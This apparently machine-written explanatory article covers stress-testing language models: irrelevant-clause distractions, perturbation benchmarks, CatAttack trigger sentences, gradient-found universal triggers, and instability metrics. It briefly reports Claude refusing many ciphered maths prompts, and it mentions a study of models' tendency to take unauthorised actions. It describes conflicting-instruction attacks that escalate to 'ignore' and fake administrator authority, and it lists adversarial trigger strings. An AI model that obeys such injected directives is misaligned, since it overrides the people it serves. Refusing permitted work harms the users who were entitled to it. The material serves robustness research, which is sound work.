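# Stress prompts: testing language models with inputs designed to make them fail

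## What a stress prompt is and what it is meant to test

A stress prompt is an input designed to trigger a specified kind of failure in a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use stress prompts to find out where a model that usually answers correctly stops doing so. Most of the failures they look for are ordinary, such as a wrong sum, a lost fact or an ignored instruction.

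One stress prompt was made from a school arithmetic problem. Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the task is to work out how much she will spend on soap in a year. A model correctly answered $48. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, then added a sentence about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. The neighbour's purchases don't affect what Maria spends on soap, but the model now multiplied $8 by twelve and answered $96. When the prompt told it to break the problem into parts, it mistook the ten months for the life of a bar of soap and answered $960.

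They repeated this with 100 problems and many different irrelevant sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, their main model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems.

Later models made similar mistakes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini, the worst-affected model, lost more than 65% of its accuracy on a set of such problems.

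This weakness has since shrunk considerably, though unevenly. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports tests of freely downloadable models on deduction puzzles padded with irrelevant rules. Most models' accuracy held steady with 32 irrelevant rules, and some models still scored 100% with 128. One model trained for reasoning, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% with 64. Neither size nor reasoning training reliably predicted which models would stay accurate.

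### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

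Picking each token is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, while at higher settings it picks less probable ones more often. The same prompt can therefore produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature zero. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence, so careful testers run each prompt several times.

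The context window is the amount of text the model can use at once, including instructions, any documents, and the conversation and answer so far. Text outside the window does not affect the next token.

A neural network computes the probabilities by passing the input through a stack of layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes each layer as turning the data into a more abstract representation. Training fixes the strengths of the network's connections, known as weights. The activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer and token position while it processes a particular text, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Most current models also have an attention mechanism, which lets the computation at one token use information from earlier ones. A sentence about shampoo can therefore change the activations at every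 later token, including those where the model calculates the price of soap.

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to act as an assistant. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using an instruction-tuned model.

An assistant's input usually comes as messages with different roles. The developer of an application supplies the system message, which comes before the user's messages and is meant to outrank them. OpenAI (2024) renamed it the "developer" message in a specification of how its models should behave. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source. Researchers call this rule the instruction hierarchy, and OpenAI's version is the "Chain of Command" in *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

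Many recent models also generate intermediate steps before the final answer. Steps that people can read form a visible reasoning trace. A trace can be very helpful to a tester. In the kiwi problem, it shows exactly where the written calculation uses the five. But the model samples the trace token by token, like the rest of its output, and the trace may not accurately record the computation in the layers.

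### What a benchmark score leaves out

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its result is the proportion the model gets right. GSM8K, the collection behind the soap problem, has 1,319 test questions in school arithmetic. A stress prompt is meant to show what change makes the model stop answering correctly, and what it does instead. This requires a control, which is a matched prompt that differs only in the feature being tested. For Maria's soap, the control is the same problem without the neighbour.

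Models can rank differently on original and altered prompts. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, gave four models altered versions of the same 100 arithmetic problems, graded by severity and screened to keep the correct answer unchanged. On the original problems, gpt-4o-mini scored 89% and the much smaller phi4-mini scored 72%. When irrelevant sentences were added, gpt-4o-mini scored 68% and phi4-mini 73%, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered prompts. The original scores would therefore be little help in choosing between the two models for work with cluttered documents.

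Golsefid also recorded where each model collapsed, meaning that its performance fell far below its own unstressed baseline, whatever the cause. The threshold here was 80% of the baseline. Irrelevant sentences made only gpt-4o-mini collapse. Conflicting instructions made all four models collapse, including the two that withstood every change of wording, layout and context. None of the four is a leading model now, so the pattern is more interesting than the scores.

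Stronger models can be less stable than their average accuracy suggests. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found that placing meaningless text before a question barely changed gpt-5.5's average accuracy, but changed some individual answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *QMFOL* (2026) includes a logic puzzle that GPT-5.4-High got wrong in its original form but right when five distracting rules were added, though a single case could be chance.

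All of these results concern behavioural robustness, which is how little a model's outputs change when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. Internal robustness is how stable the information and computation inside the network are under the same changes. A model can have either without the other. It might answer $48 with and without the neighbour but compute the answer differently each time. It might also output $96 while its activations still contain everything needed to reach $48. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from outputs alone, so they train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, or use steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to see whether behaviour changes.

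### Where stress prompts come from

Some stress prompts imitate variation in normal use, such as typing errors, changed names or a different layout. People write others with a particular failure in mind. A third kind comes from an optimiser, a program that tries changes to the text and keeps those that make the model do worse. A prompt's origin affects what we can conclude from a failure. If a typing error changes an answer, users will run into that failure. When an optimiser has needed thousands of trials to find a string of words that makes the model fail, we know the failure exists but learn very little about how often anyone would run into it.

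All three approaches are older than today's chatbots. The early work was on smaller systems trained for a single task.

**2017: distracting sentences.** Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested systems that answered questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. One question concerned the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, John Elway. They added a sentence saying that a quarterback named Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system answered Jeff Dean. To make such sentences they swapped key words in the question for near neighbours or opposites, invented an answer of the right type, turned the result into a statement and paid people to correct the grammar. They then compared accuracy on the original examples with what they called adversarial accuracy:

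Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

Here f is the system, D is the set of test examples, and A is the procedure that alters a paragraph p, question q and answer a. The function v scores the system's answer by its word overlap with the correct answer. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. When a program instead searched for any ten words that lowered the score, whether or not they were grammatical, the average score of four systems fell to about 7%.

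Such figures are meaningful only if the question still has the same right answer after the alteration. Jia and Liang therefore tested people on the altered paragraphs, and their score dropped by only 3.4 points when the added sentence was picked at random from the approved set. They called the systems' weakness overstability, meaning that the systems mistook a sentence that shared words with the question for an answer to it.

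In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same error on any input. Their program started with a filler, such as "the" repeated, and improved it over batches of examples. It chose replacement tokens using the gradient, which estimates how a small change in each token's numerical representation would affect the error. One of the tasks they tested was judging whether a second sentence follows from a first. On pairs where it does follow, putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03%.

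"Nobody" arguably changes the sentence's meaning, which would make it a poor test, but "championship" does not negate anything and still cut the same model's accuracy to 0.83%. The trigger words also matched known biases in the training data, where certain words tended to appear with certain labels, so the search had found a shortcut that the models had learned.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) returned to everyday variation in *Beyond Accuracy*, using a testing method called CheckList. In its invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output and counts any change in the output as a failure. Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed 20.8% of the tests in which they replaced one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline. Such a test takes little work because the tester doesn't need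 to know the right answer, but for the same reason a model that is consistently wrong in the same way will pass. Ribeiro and colleagues took the term "behavioural testing" from software engineering, where it means checking a system's outputs against its inputs without knowing how the system works inside.

### One wrong answer, several possible causes

When a model answers $96, it may lack the knowledge or skill the problem needs, or it may have the skill and fail to use it here. The test may also be badly made, so that the score reflects something else. The output is the same in each case, and most disputes about stress prompts are over which explanation is right.

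Missing ability is the easiest to check for because it also lowers scores in the control condition. With no worked example, only the instruction to think step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 44% of the original problems and 29% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. To account for errors on the originals, Shi and colleagues divide the second figure by the first, which gives about 66%, compared with 76% for the prompt with a worked example. The irrelevant sentence did harm under both prompts, but most of the failures without a worked example were already present on the original problems.

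There is also good evidence that the model had ability it did not use. When it answered each altered problem 20 times, using the prompt with a worked example, at least one answer was right for 99.7% of the problems. That is a generous standard, since a problem with three or four numbers allows some lucky combinations, and the test included only problems that at least one prompting method could solve. A majority vote over the 20 answers was right 88.1% of the time. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, an instruction that contains no arithmetic, raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. The model had the skill but did not apply it dependably, which illustrates the distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does on a given occasion).

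The kiwi problem is harder to classify. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. They also suggest that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, a model has some reason to use every number in a school problem, and a pupil might do the same. Psychologists have found that irrelevant information makes some children and even some adults less accurate. The answer of 185 is still wrong, but the drop in accuracy alone does not show that models cannot reason.

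Faults in the test can be much plainer than this. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), the model Phi4-reasoning-plus often ran past the maximum output length, which left answers cut off or unreadable to the scoring program. Such failures reveal little about the model's logical ability. The experiments also had to guard against inflated scores, because the puzzles asked whether a set of conditions could all be true together, and a model could do well by answering yes most of the time. To earn full credit for a yes, the model had to supply values that made the conditions true.

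The software around a model can also cause failures. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen failure modes, or recurring ways of going wrong, by whether they arise in the model's reasoning, in the input and context, or in the surrounding system. The scheme organises earlier reports and does not measure how common each fault is, but it helps with diagnosis. For example, when a long conversation outgrows the context window, the opening instruction can drop out of the input. To the user, the model then appears to ignore an instruction that it no longer receives. A more capable model with the same window would fail in the same way.

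## Building a prompt that triggers one failure and not another

A tester can rule out some of these explanations in advance by building the prompt carefully. Testers usually start with a seed, a task that the model already solves. They change one feature of the seed, check that the right answer has stayed the same (or changed as intended), grade how severe the change is, and run both versions under the same conditions.

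Suppose the seed problem is about a baker who fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, and the question is how many rolls she bakes. Adding that her brother bakes 20 loaves tests whether the model can ignore an irrelevant number. If the prompt also requires the answer in Roman numerals, a wrong answer could come from either the extra number or the format. Adding that 5 of the rolls burn is worse, because the tester can no longer be confident which answer is wrong. The baker has still baked 72 rolls, but a sensible reader might answer 67.

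Choosing seeds because the model solved them once can make a stress prompt look more effective than it is. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem in a collection. A tester runs it once, keeps 100 problems it solved and adds a distracting sentence to each. The model would get about 20 wrong on the second run even if the sentence had no effect, because it still has a 20% chance of failing each problem. The tester therefore needs to rerun the original seeds as a control, preferably several times.

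### Seven families of change

Golsefid applied this procedure to the 100 school arithmetic problems behind the templates of Mirzadeh and colleagues. A language model wrote altered versions of each problem in seven families. Six of them leave the right answer alone:

- Semantic Variation rewords the problem.
- Input Quality adds misspellings and other corruption.
- Structural/Format changes the layout and keeps every word.
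- Context Interference inserts irrelevant sentences on the same topic.
- Context Load pads the problem with a larger volume of inessential material.
- Conflict Instruction Stress appends directives that contradict the task.

The remaining family, Knowledge Boundary, makes the question unanswerable, so the model ought to refuse or point out what is wrong.

Each family has five levels of severity. In most families, a higher level means more of the same thing. For conflicting instructions, the level depends on wording: "perhaps" puts a directive at level 1, a hint at the wrong operation at level 2, "ignore" at level 3, "you must" at level 4, and a claim to speak as an administrator at level 5. Knowledge Boundary's levels are five different kinds of unanswerable question, from missing information (level 1) to an impossible premise (level 5), so its level 5 is not a stronger version of its level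 1.

Every candidate then had to pass validity gates, automatic checks that reject a test if its right answer may have changed. One gate checked the numbers. In four families a language model checked that the new text still implied the old one, and in most families a model acting as judge also examined the change. For conflicting instructions, the judge was the only check on meaning. Of the 5,673 candidates generated, 4,473 passed.

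Golsefid measured the severity of each admitted test and did not rely on the level requested from the generator. A candidate requested at level 3 that measured as level 2 counted as level 2. For five of the families the measure was the proportion of the text that had changed:

magnitude = 1 − 2M/T

Here M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. Adding a 100-character sentence to a 200-character problem leaves 200 matching characters in a combined 500, which gives a magnitude of 1 − 400/500 = 0.2. Putting a minus sign in front of the number of apples in the same problem makes the premise impossible, but the magnitude is only about 0.0025 because the measure compares characters, not meaning.

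### Accuracy, Stability and the Collapse Point

Golsefid summarises each model's results in three figures. For n tests, let cᵢ be 1 if the model gets test i right and 0 if it does not, let mᵢ be the test's magnitude, and let acc(Lₖ) be the accuracy at level k, with L₀ standing for the unaltered problems. Then:

Accuracy = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

Stability = Σ cᵢmᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Collapse Point = the lowest k for which acc(Lₖ) < 0.80 × acc(L₀)

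Stability gives more weight to the heavily altered tests. A model that never falls below 80% of its baseline has no Collapse Point.

Take an invented model that solves 90% of the unaltered problems, which puts its threshold at 0.72. It faces one family of changes, with 20 tests at each level:

| Level | Magnitude of each test | Correct out of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 18 | 0.90 |
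| 2 | 0.2 | 17 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.40 |

The model gets 70 of the 100 tests right, so its accuracy is 0.70. For Stability, the correct answers contribute 18 × 0.1 + 17 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.3 + 12 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.5 = 18.5, out of a possible 30, which gives 0.62. The Collapse Point is level 4.

If the column of correct answers is reversed, the model gets 8 right at level 1 and 18 at level 5. Accuracy is still 0.70, but Stability rises to 0.78 and the Collapse Point moves to level 1, even though the model does well at the higher levels. The Collapse Point is easiest to interpret when accuracy falls steadily, so it helps to look at the whole curve before relying on it.

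### Where the four models failed

Golsefid tested OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-4o-mini, Google's gemini-2.5-flash and Microsoft's small phi4-mini. The table gives Stability for each family as a percentage, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there was one. The top row shows accuracy on the unaltered problems, averaged over three runs.

| Family | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
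|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered problems | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Semantic Variation | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Input Quality | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 (level 2) |
| Structural/Format | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Context Interference | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 (level 1) | 72.9 |
| Context Load | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 (level 3) | 77.6 |
| Conflict Instruction Stress | 87.1 (level 5) | 74.0 (level 5) | 69.2 (level 2) | 56.1 (level 4) |
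| Knowledge Boundary | 69.5 (level 3) | 66.2 (level 3) | 70.9 (level 3) | 76.8 (level 5) |

Rewording the prompt or changing its layout did not make any model collapse. Misspellings badly hurt phi4-mini but barely affected the others. Extra text of either kind caused trouble for gpt-4o-mini.

Some models failed under much weaker conflicting instructions than others. A hint at the wrong operation was enough to make gpt-4o-mini fail, whereas o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash failed only when the directive claimed an administrator's authority. These answers may not all be mistakes, because the directive was part of the same text as the problem, and a model that obeyed it may have been following the latest request. A test of instruction priority needs a stated rule about whose instruction takes priority.

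All four models also struggled with questions that had impossible premises. Of these, phi4-mini flagged 47%, and the other three flagged only 7% or 8%. Usually the model did the arithmetic and gave a number instead. By comparison, the models flagged 92% to 95% of questions with missing information, 78% to 90% of those citing fabricated evidence, 36% to 74% of those asking for values that nobody could know yet, and 33% to 67% of those about invented entities.

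This happened even though the prompt for these questions included a warning about false premises and impossible scenarios, and an instruction not to invent an answer. The warning makes the failure more striking, but it also makes the baseline problems a poor control, because their prompt was different and had no warning. A matched control would put the same warning before answerable problems, which would also show whether phi4-mini is better at spotting impossible premises or just refuses more often.

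The Knowledge Boundary Collapse Points are also hard to compare because each model's threshold depends on the proportion of ordinary sums it solves. A model collapses when the proportion of bad questions it flags falls below that threshold. Phi4-mini solves fewer sums than o4-mini, so its threshold is about 0.58, compared with 0.78 for o4-mini. No model flagged more than 74% of the unknowable values at level 3, so phi4-mini would have collapsed there too under o4-mini's threshold.

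Golsefid, the study's only author, used one kind of task and models that are now old or small. One of the models under test, gpt-4o-mini, also scored the Knowledge Boundary responses. Golsefid acknowledges that the judging may be biased and recommends checking a sample against human ratings.

Checking is worthwhile because a clause meant to be irrelevant may change the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* reported large drops in accuracy when problems contained an irrelevant clause, like the one about the smaller kiwis. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2026 rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, which lowered accuracy about as much as the originals had. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. On those 117, accuracy dropped by at most two percentage points, which is statistically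 indistinguishable from zero. One rejected clause said that a player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could reasonably change the total.

The sample of 117 is small, and the strict filter may have kept the easiest distractions. A second, more lenient model kept 36% of the clauses, but accuracy on those did not fall detectably either. Golsefid's gates passed 79% of candidates across all families. A stricter judge might have rejected many of the irrelevant sentences, and it is unclear how much of gpt-4o-mini's collapse would then remain.

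### How testers find prompts

Golsefid decided in advance which kinds of failure to look for, and people who write prompts by hand do the same. Handwritten prompts are easy to interpret, but they expose only the failures that somebody has thought of, and an author who knows a model's habits will tend to write prompts that exploit those habits.

Templates make it easy to produce many versions of a problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in 100 problems with placeholders, so that a program could fill them in and compute each new answer. The full set has 5,000 questions. But fifty versions of one problem are much less informative than fifty different problems, because an awkward phrase in the template recurs in all of them. Psychologists use the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the error of treating the particular sentences in a study as if they stood for language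 in general. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* allowed for this in its rerun by resampling whole templates when calculating margins of error. The same caution applies to Golsefid's 4,473 tests, which all derive from 100 problems.

A fixed rule can also transform the text of a problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 rules, including ciphers and reversed text, to problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for schools. Leading models mostly still performed well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers a mathematics score as much as a wrong answer does, but it is a different failure and is weak evidence about mathematical ability.

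Another approach is to have a second model search for prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained what they call investigator models. The tester names a behaviour, such as stating a falsehood, and the investigator writes prompts likely to produce it. In terms of probability, it approximates

p(prompt | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | prompt) × p(prompt)

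so it favours prompts that both trigger the behaviour and are plausible as text. Training begins with a model that works backwards from responses to prompts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, then makes it more effective. A search like this tends to settle on one trick and repeat it, so each further round of training rewards prompts that earlier rounds missed. The prompts remained readable and used a variety of strategies, and for hallucination they succeeded 85% of the time.

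Gradient search, which Wallace and colleagues used to find their triggers, needs access to a model's internals, but the strings it finds often work on other models too. How well they transfer may depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes strings built to make two small reasoning models, a Qwen model and a LLaMA model, generate more text. The strings found on the Qwen model, which shares a tokenizer with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lengthened R1's output by 260 tokens on average, while those found on the LLaMA model, which uses a different tokenizer, shortened it by 87.

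The same experiment triggered one failure without another. On school arithmetic, the LLaMA model's reasoning grew from 574 tokens to 1,914, but its accuracy also rose from 70% to 92%, so someone checking only the answers would have concluded that the strings helped.

A program that searches only for errors will also find cases where the model is right but is scored as wrong. In *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a search for words that would mislead a fact-checking model found 18 leading triggers, and eight were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". The strongest trigger cut the model's score to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also reversed the meaning of the claims, so the model was often right to change its verdict. When the search also rewarded staying close to the original meaning, the triggers became more valid but less effective.

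### CatAttack

CatAttack is a search for irrelevant sentences that make reasoning models fail at mathematics. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o add text to a problem, DeepSeek V3 try to solve it, and a third model compare the result with the known answer. After each correct answer, GPT-4o revised its addition, up to 20 times. The search used V3 in place of the real target, DeepSeek-R1, because R1 generates its reasoning first and so takes much longer to answer.

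V3 initially got 382 of 2,000 problems wrong, and Rajeev and colleagues set these aside. The search then got a wrong answer from V3 on 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%. Many of these failures could be due to chance, because the search had 20 tries at each problem. A model with a 2% risk of error on each try would fail at least once on about a third of the problems, even if the additions had no effect.

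R1 appeared to get 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning, and that R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 real failures.

They then chose three sentences that they could attach to any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
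- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

Even here, whether the added advice is irrelevant depends on the problem. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months. The correct answer for her monthly revenue is $4,000, but a model answered $4,625 when the savings advice was added. Kim would need exactly that much if she saved a fifth of her profit before paying off the store, so the model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem.

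The question about 175 is relevant to the problem because it suggests an answer. R1 correctly gave a side of a triangle as 61 on the original problem. With the suggestion attached, its output grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420 and its answer changed to 175, with the explanation that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". This looks more like following a hint than being distracted.

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on 225 further problems. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the suggested answer doubled it. The cat sentence did not change R1's error rate, but it multiplied the error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs by 1.24. Yet the paper's abstract states that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

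In the main result, the triggers triple R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences produced a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail. Even without triggers, three independent tries at a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one wrong answer about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The true figure would probably be somewhat lower, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. Still, without a comparison to three extra runs of the unaltered problem, the tripling is weak evidence that the triggers cause errors.

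A later version of the study used 1,000 school problems. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's*, a summary by the machine learning software company Weights & Biases, some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. A relative increase can be this large when few answers were wrong to begin with. For example, a 700% increase would take an error rate from 0.5% to 4%. According to the same summary, telling the models to ignore unrelated statements helped somewhat, and further training protected them only against triggers they had already seen. In the instructions for the published code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, the tester picks the best sentences by hand and then runs each one six times on a separate set of problems. This is a sounder design than scoring the sentences on the problems that produced them.

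*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* includes an independent test of the cat sentence on two models trained on R1's outputs, using two sets of 50 problems. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the original in every condition, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Ten random tokens, used as a control, changed accuracy by up to six points. With 50 problems, each answer changes accuracy by two points, so the test could not have detected a rise in errors from 1.5% to 3%, but it does make a large effect on these models unlikely.

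### Why found prompts cannot measure frequency

Searches exaggerate how often prompts cause failures because they keep the prompts that did best in testing. Suppose a program tests 1,000 sentences on 50 problems each, but the sentences have no effect and the model gets 4% of such problems wrong anyway. The model will make an average of two errors per sentence, but probably seven or eight with the sentence that looks most harmful. On 50 new problems, it would make about two errors with that same sentence.

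Testing on new documents removes this exaggeration. *FlipJev* (2026) describes a search for short endings that change a model's decision about a document. The experiment then applied each ending to documents that the search had not used, with ten new queries for each. The endings' effect depended on the type of question. Those found with one type left the answers to a multiple-choice version correct on all 150 new documents, and a search against the multiple-choice version found different endings.

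Even a well-tested trigger shows only what happens when someone uses it. The 85% success rate that Li and colleagues report is for prompts written to cause hallucination, which most users don't write. The same applies to Bloom, a tool from Anthropic in which a model generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour. Its "elicitation rate" is the proportion of runs on these scenarios that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour. The rate is useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but it doesn't predict how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use.

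To estimate how often a model will fail, a tester needs prompts that resemble those the model will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each query in a sample produces a given behaviour, then use the largest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen over far more queries than anyone could test. A query that fails on average once in 1,000 tries has about a 90% chance of not failing in 100 tries, but would fail about 1,000 times in a million.

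Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems, uses search to obtain a more limited estimate. It explains on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, that it trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour, then calculates a lower bound on how often and how strongly the behaviour occurs. A low bound does not show that a failure is rare, since the agents may have missed the prompts that cause it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute estimated how 12 features of a model's situation affect its tendency to take unauthorised actions. They took explicit measures against a related mistake, circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data both to pick out an effect and to measure its size.

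## Measuring how much answers change when nothing important has

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, because it counts right answers without recording which questions they belong to. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A tester adds an irrelevant sentence to every question, and the model again gets 80 right, but six answers have changed from right to wrong and six others from wrong to right. The six new right answers don't help someone who needed one of the six that were lost. The flip rate counts both kinds of change, so here it is 12%.

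A flip rate needs a control, because sampling alone makes answers flip. If a model has probability p of getting a question right, then in two runs of the same prompt, one will be right and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose the model always solves 60 of 100 questions, never solves 10, and has a two-in-three chance on each of the other 30. It will average 80 correct answers, and about 13 outcomes will differ between two runs of the same prompts (30 × 2 × 2/3 × 1/3). So if 12 outcomes flip when an irrelevant sentence is added, the sentence may have had nothing to do with it. To find out, the tester has to run every question many times, both with the sentence and without it.

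### Meaningless text and stable averages

Zhang and colleagues did this on a large scale, using pseudo-words as the irrelevant text. These were random strings of three to eight letters, excluding any that were common in English. They made ten such texts of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Each model answered each question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, twice for each text. Most of the models answered without generating reasoning first.

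For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's success rate with the pseudo-words minus its success rate without them. Over N questions, instability is the average size of this change, whichever way it goes:

INS = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

If one question goes from 18 right answers in 20 to 10, its Δ is −0.4. If another goes from 6 to 14, its Δ is +0.4. The average change is zero, but INS is 0.4. INS measures shifts in the chance of success, so it differs from a flip rate, which counts changed answers. A second measure, worst-tail degradation (WTD), is the average drop among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most.

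Chance inflates both measures, because an absolute value can't be negative and the worst tenth of the questions will include some that were merely unlucky. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew mock "with" and "without" groups from the answers given without pseudo-words, calculated the INS and WTD for these groups, and subtracted them from the measured values. The correction probably leaves a little noise, because it treats a question the model happened to get right 20 times out of 20 as having no randomness.

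The corrected results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy without pseudo-words | Average change | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
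| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The average accuracy of gpt-4.1 did not change, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by almost 20 points. Its success rate barely changed on most questions, and the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88.3% of the total change.

The pseudo-words sometimes raised accuracy. On GPQA, gemini-3.1-flash-lite gained 8.5 points, which gave it the highest INS in the study, 13.6. Mistral-Large-3 had a similar INS on GPQA, 11.3, but its accuracy fell by 3 points and its WTD was 53.2. A low INS can also be misleading. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an INS of only 1.0, but it answered just 3.8% of the questions correctly without the pseudo-words, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

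Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to produce measurable instability. For gpt-5.4, WTD kept rising as the text grew from 10 tokens to 10,000, whereas for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. In gpt-5.4, the correlation across questions between the effects of 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 tokens it was only 0.08.

Letting a model reason before answering removed much of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-4.1 to work step by step, its INS on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its WTD from 19.7 to 6.4. A low reasoning setting had a similarly large effect on gpt-5.4, but raising it from medium to high did not reduce WTD further. At the high setting, gpt-5.4 made almost no new calculation errors, though it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. The figures in the table are therefore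 poor predictors of how these models behave with reasoning switched on.

Different models changed their answers on different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The lists of the 50 questions (out of 500) on which each model got worse the most had about eight questions in common between two models, compared with about five expected by chance. A tester therefore can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another. Ambiguous wording did not predict which questions would change. A model's uncertainty, measured by how often it got the question right without the pseudo-words, modestly predicted how large the change would be but not its direction.

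Some of this apparent independence may be noise, because each question had only 20 answers per condition and rough estimates pull correlations towards zero. Zhang and colleagues also compared four kinds of irrelevant text on gpt-5.4 and found that their effects on individual MMLU-Pro questions were correlated at 0.37. This suggests that a model is generally fragile on some questions. But if the comparisons shared the same baseline answers, a baseline score that was low by chance would make every kind of text look helpful, which alone would produce some correlation.

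### The irrelevant clauses of 2024

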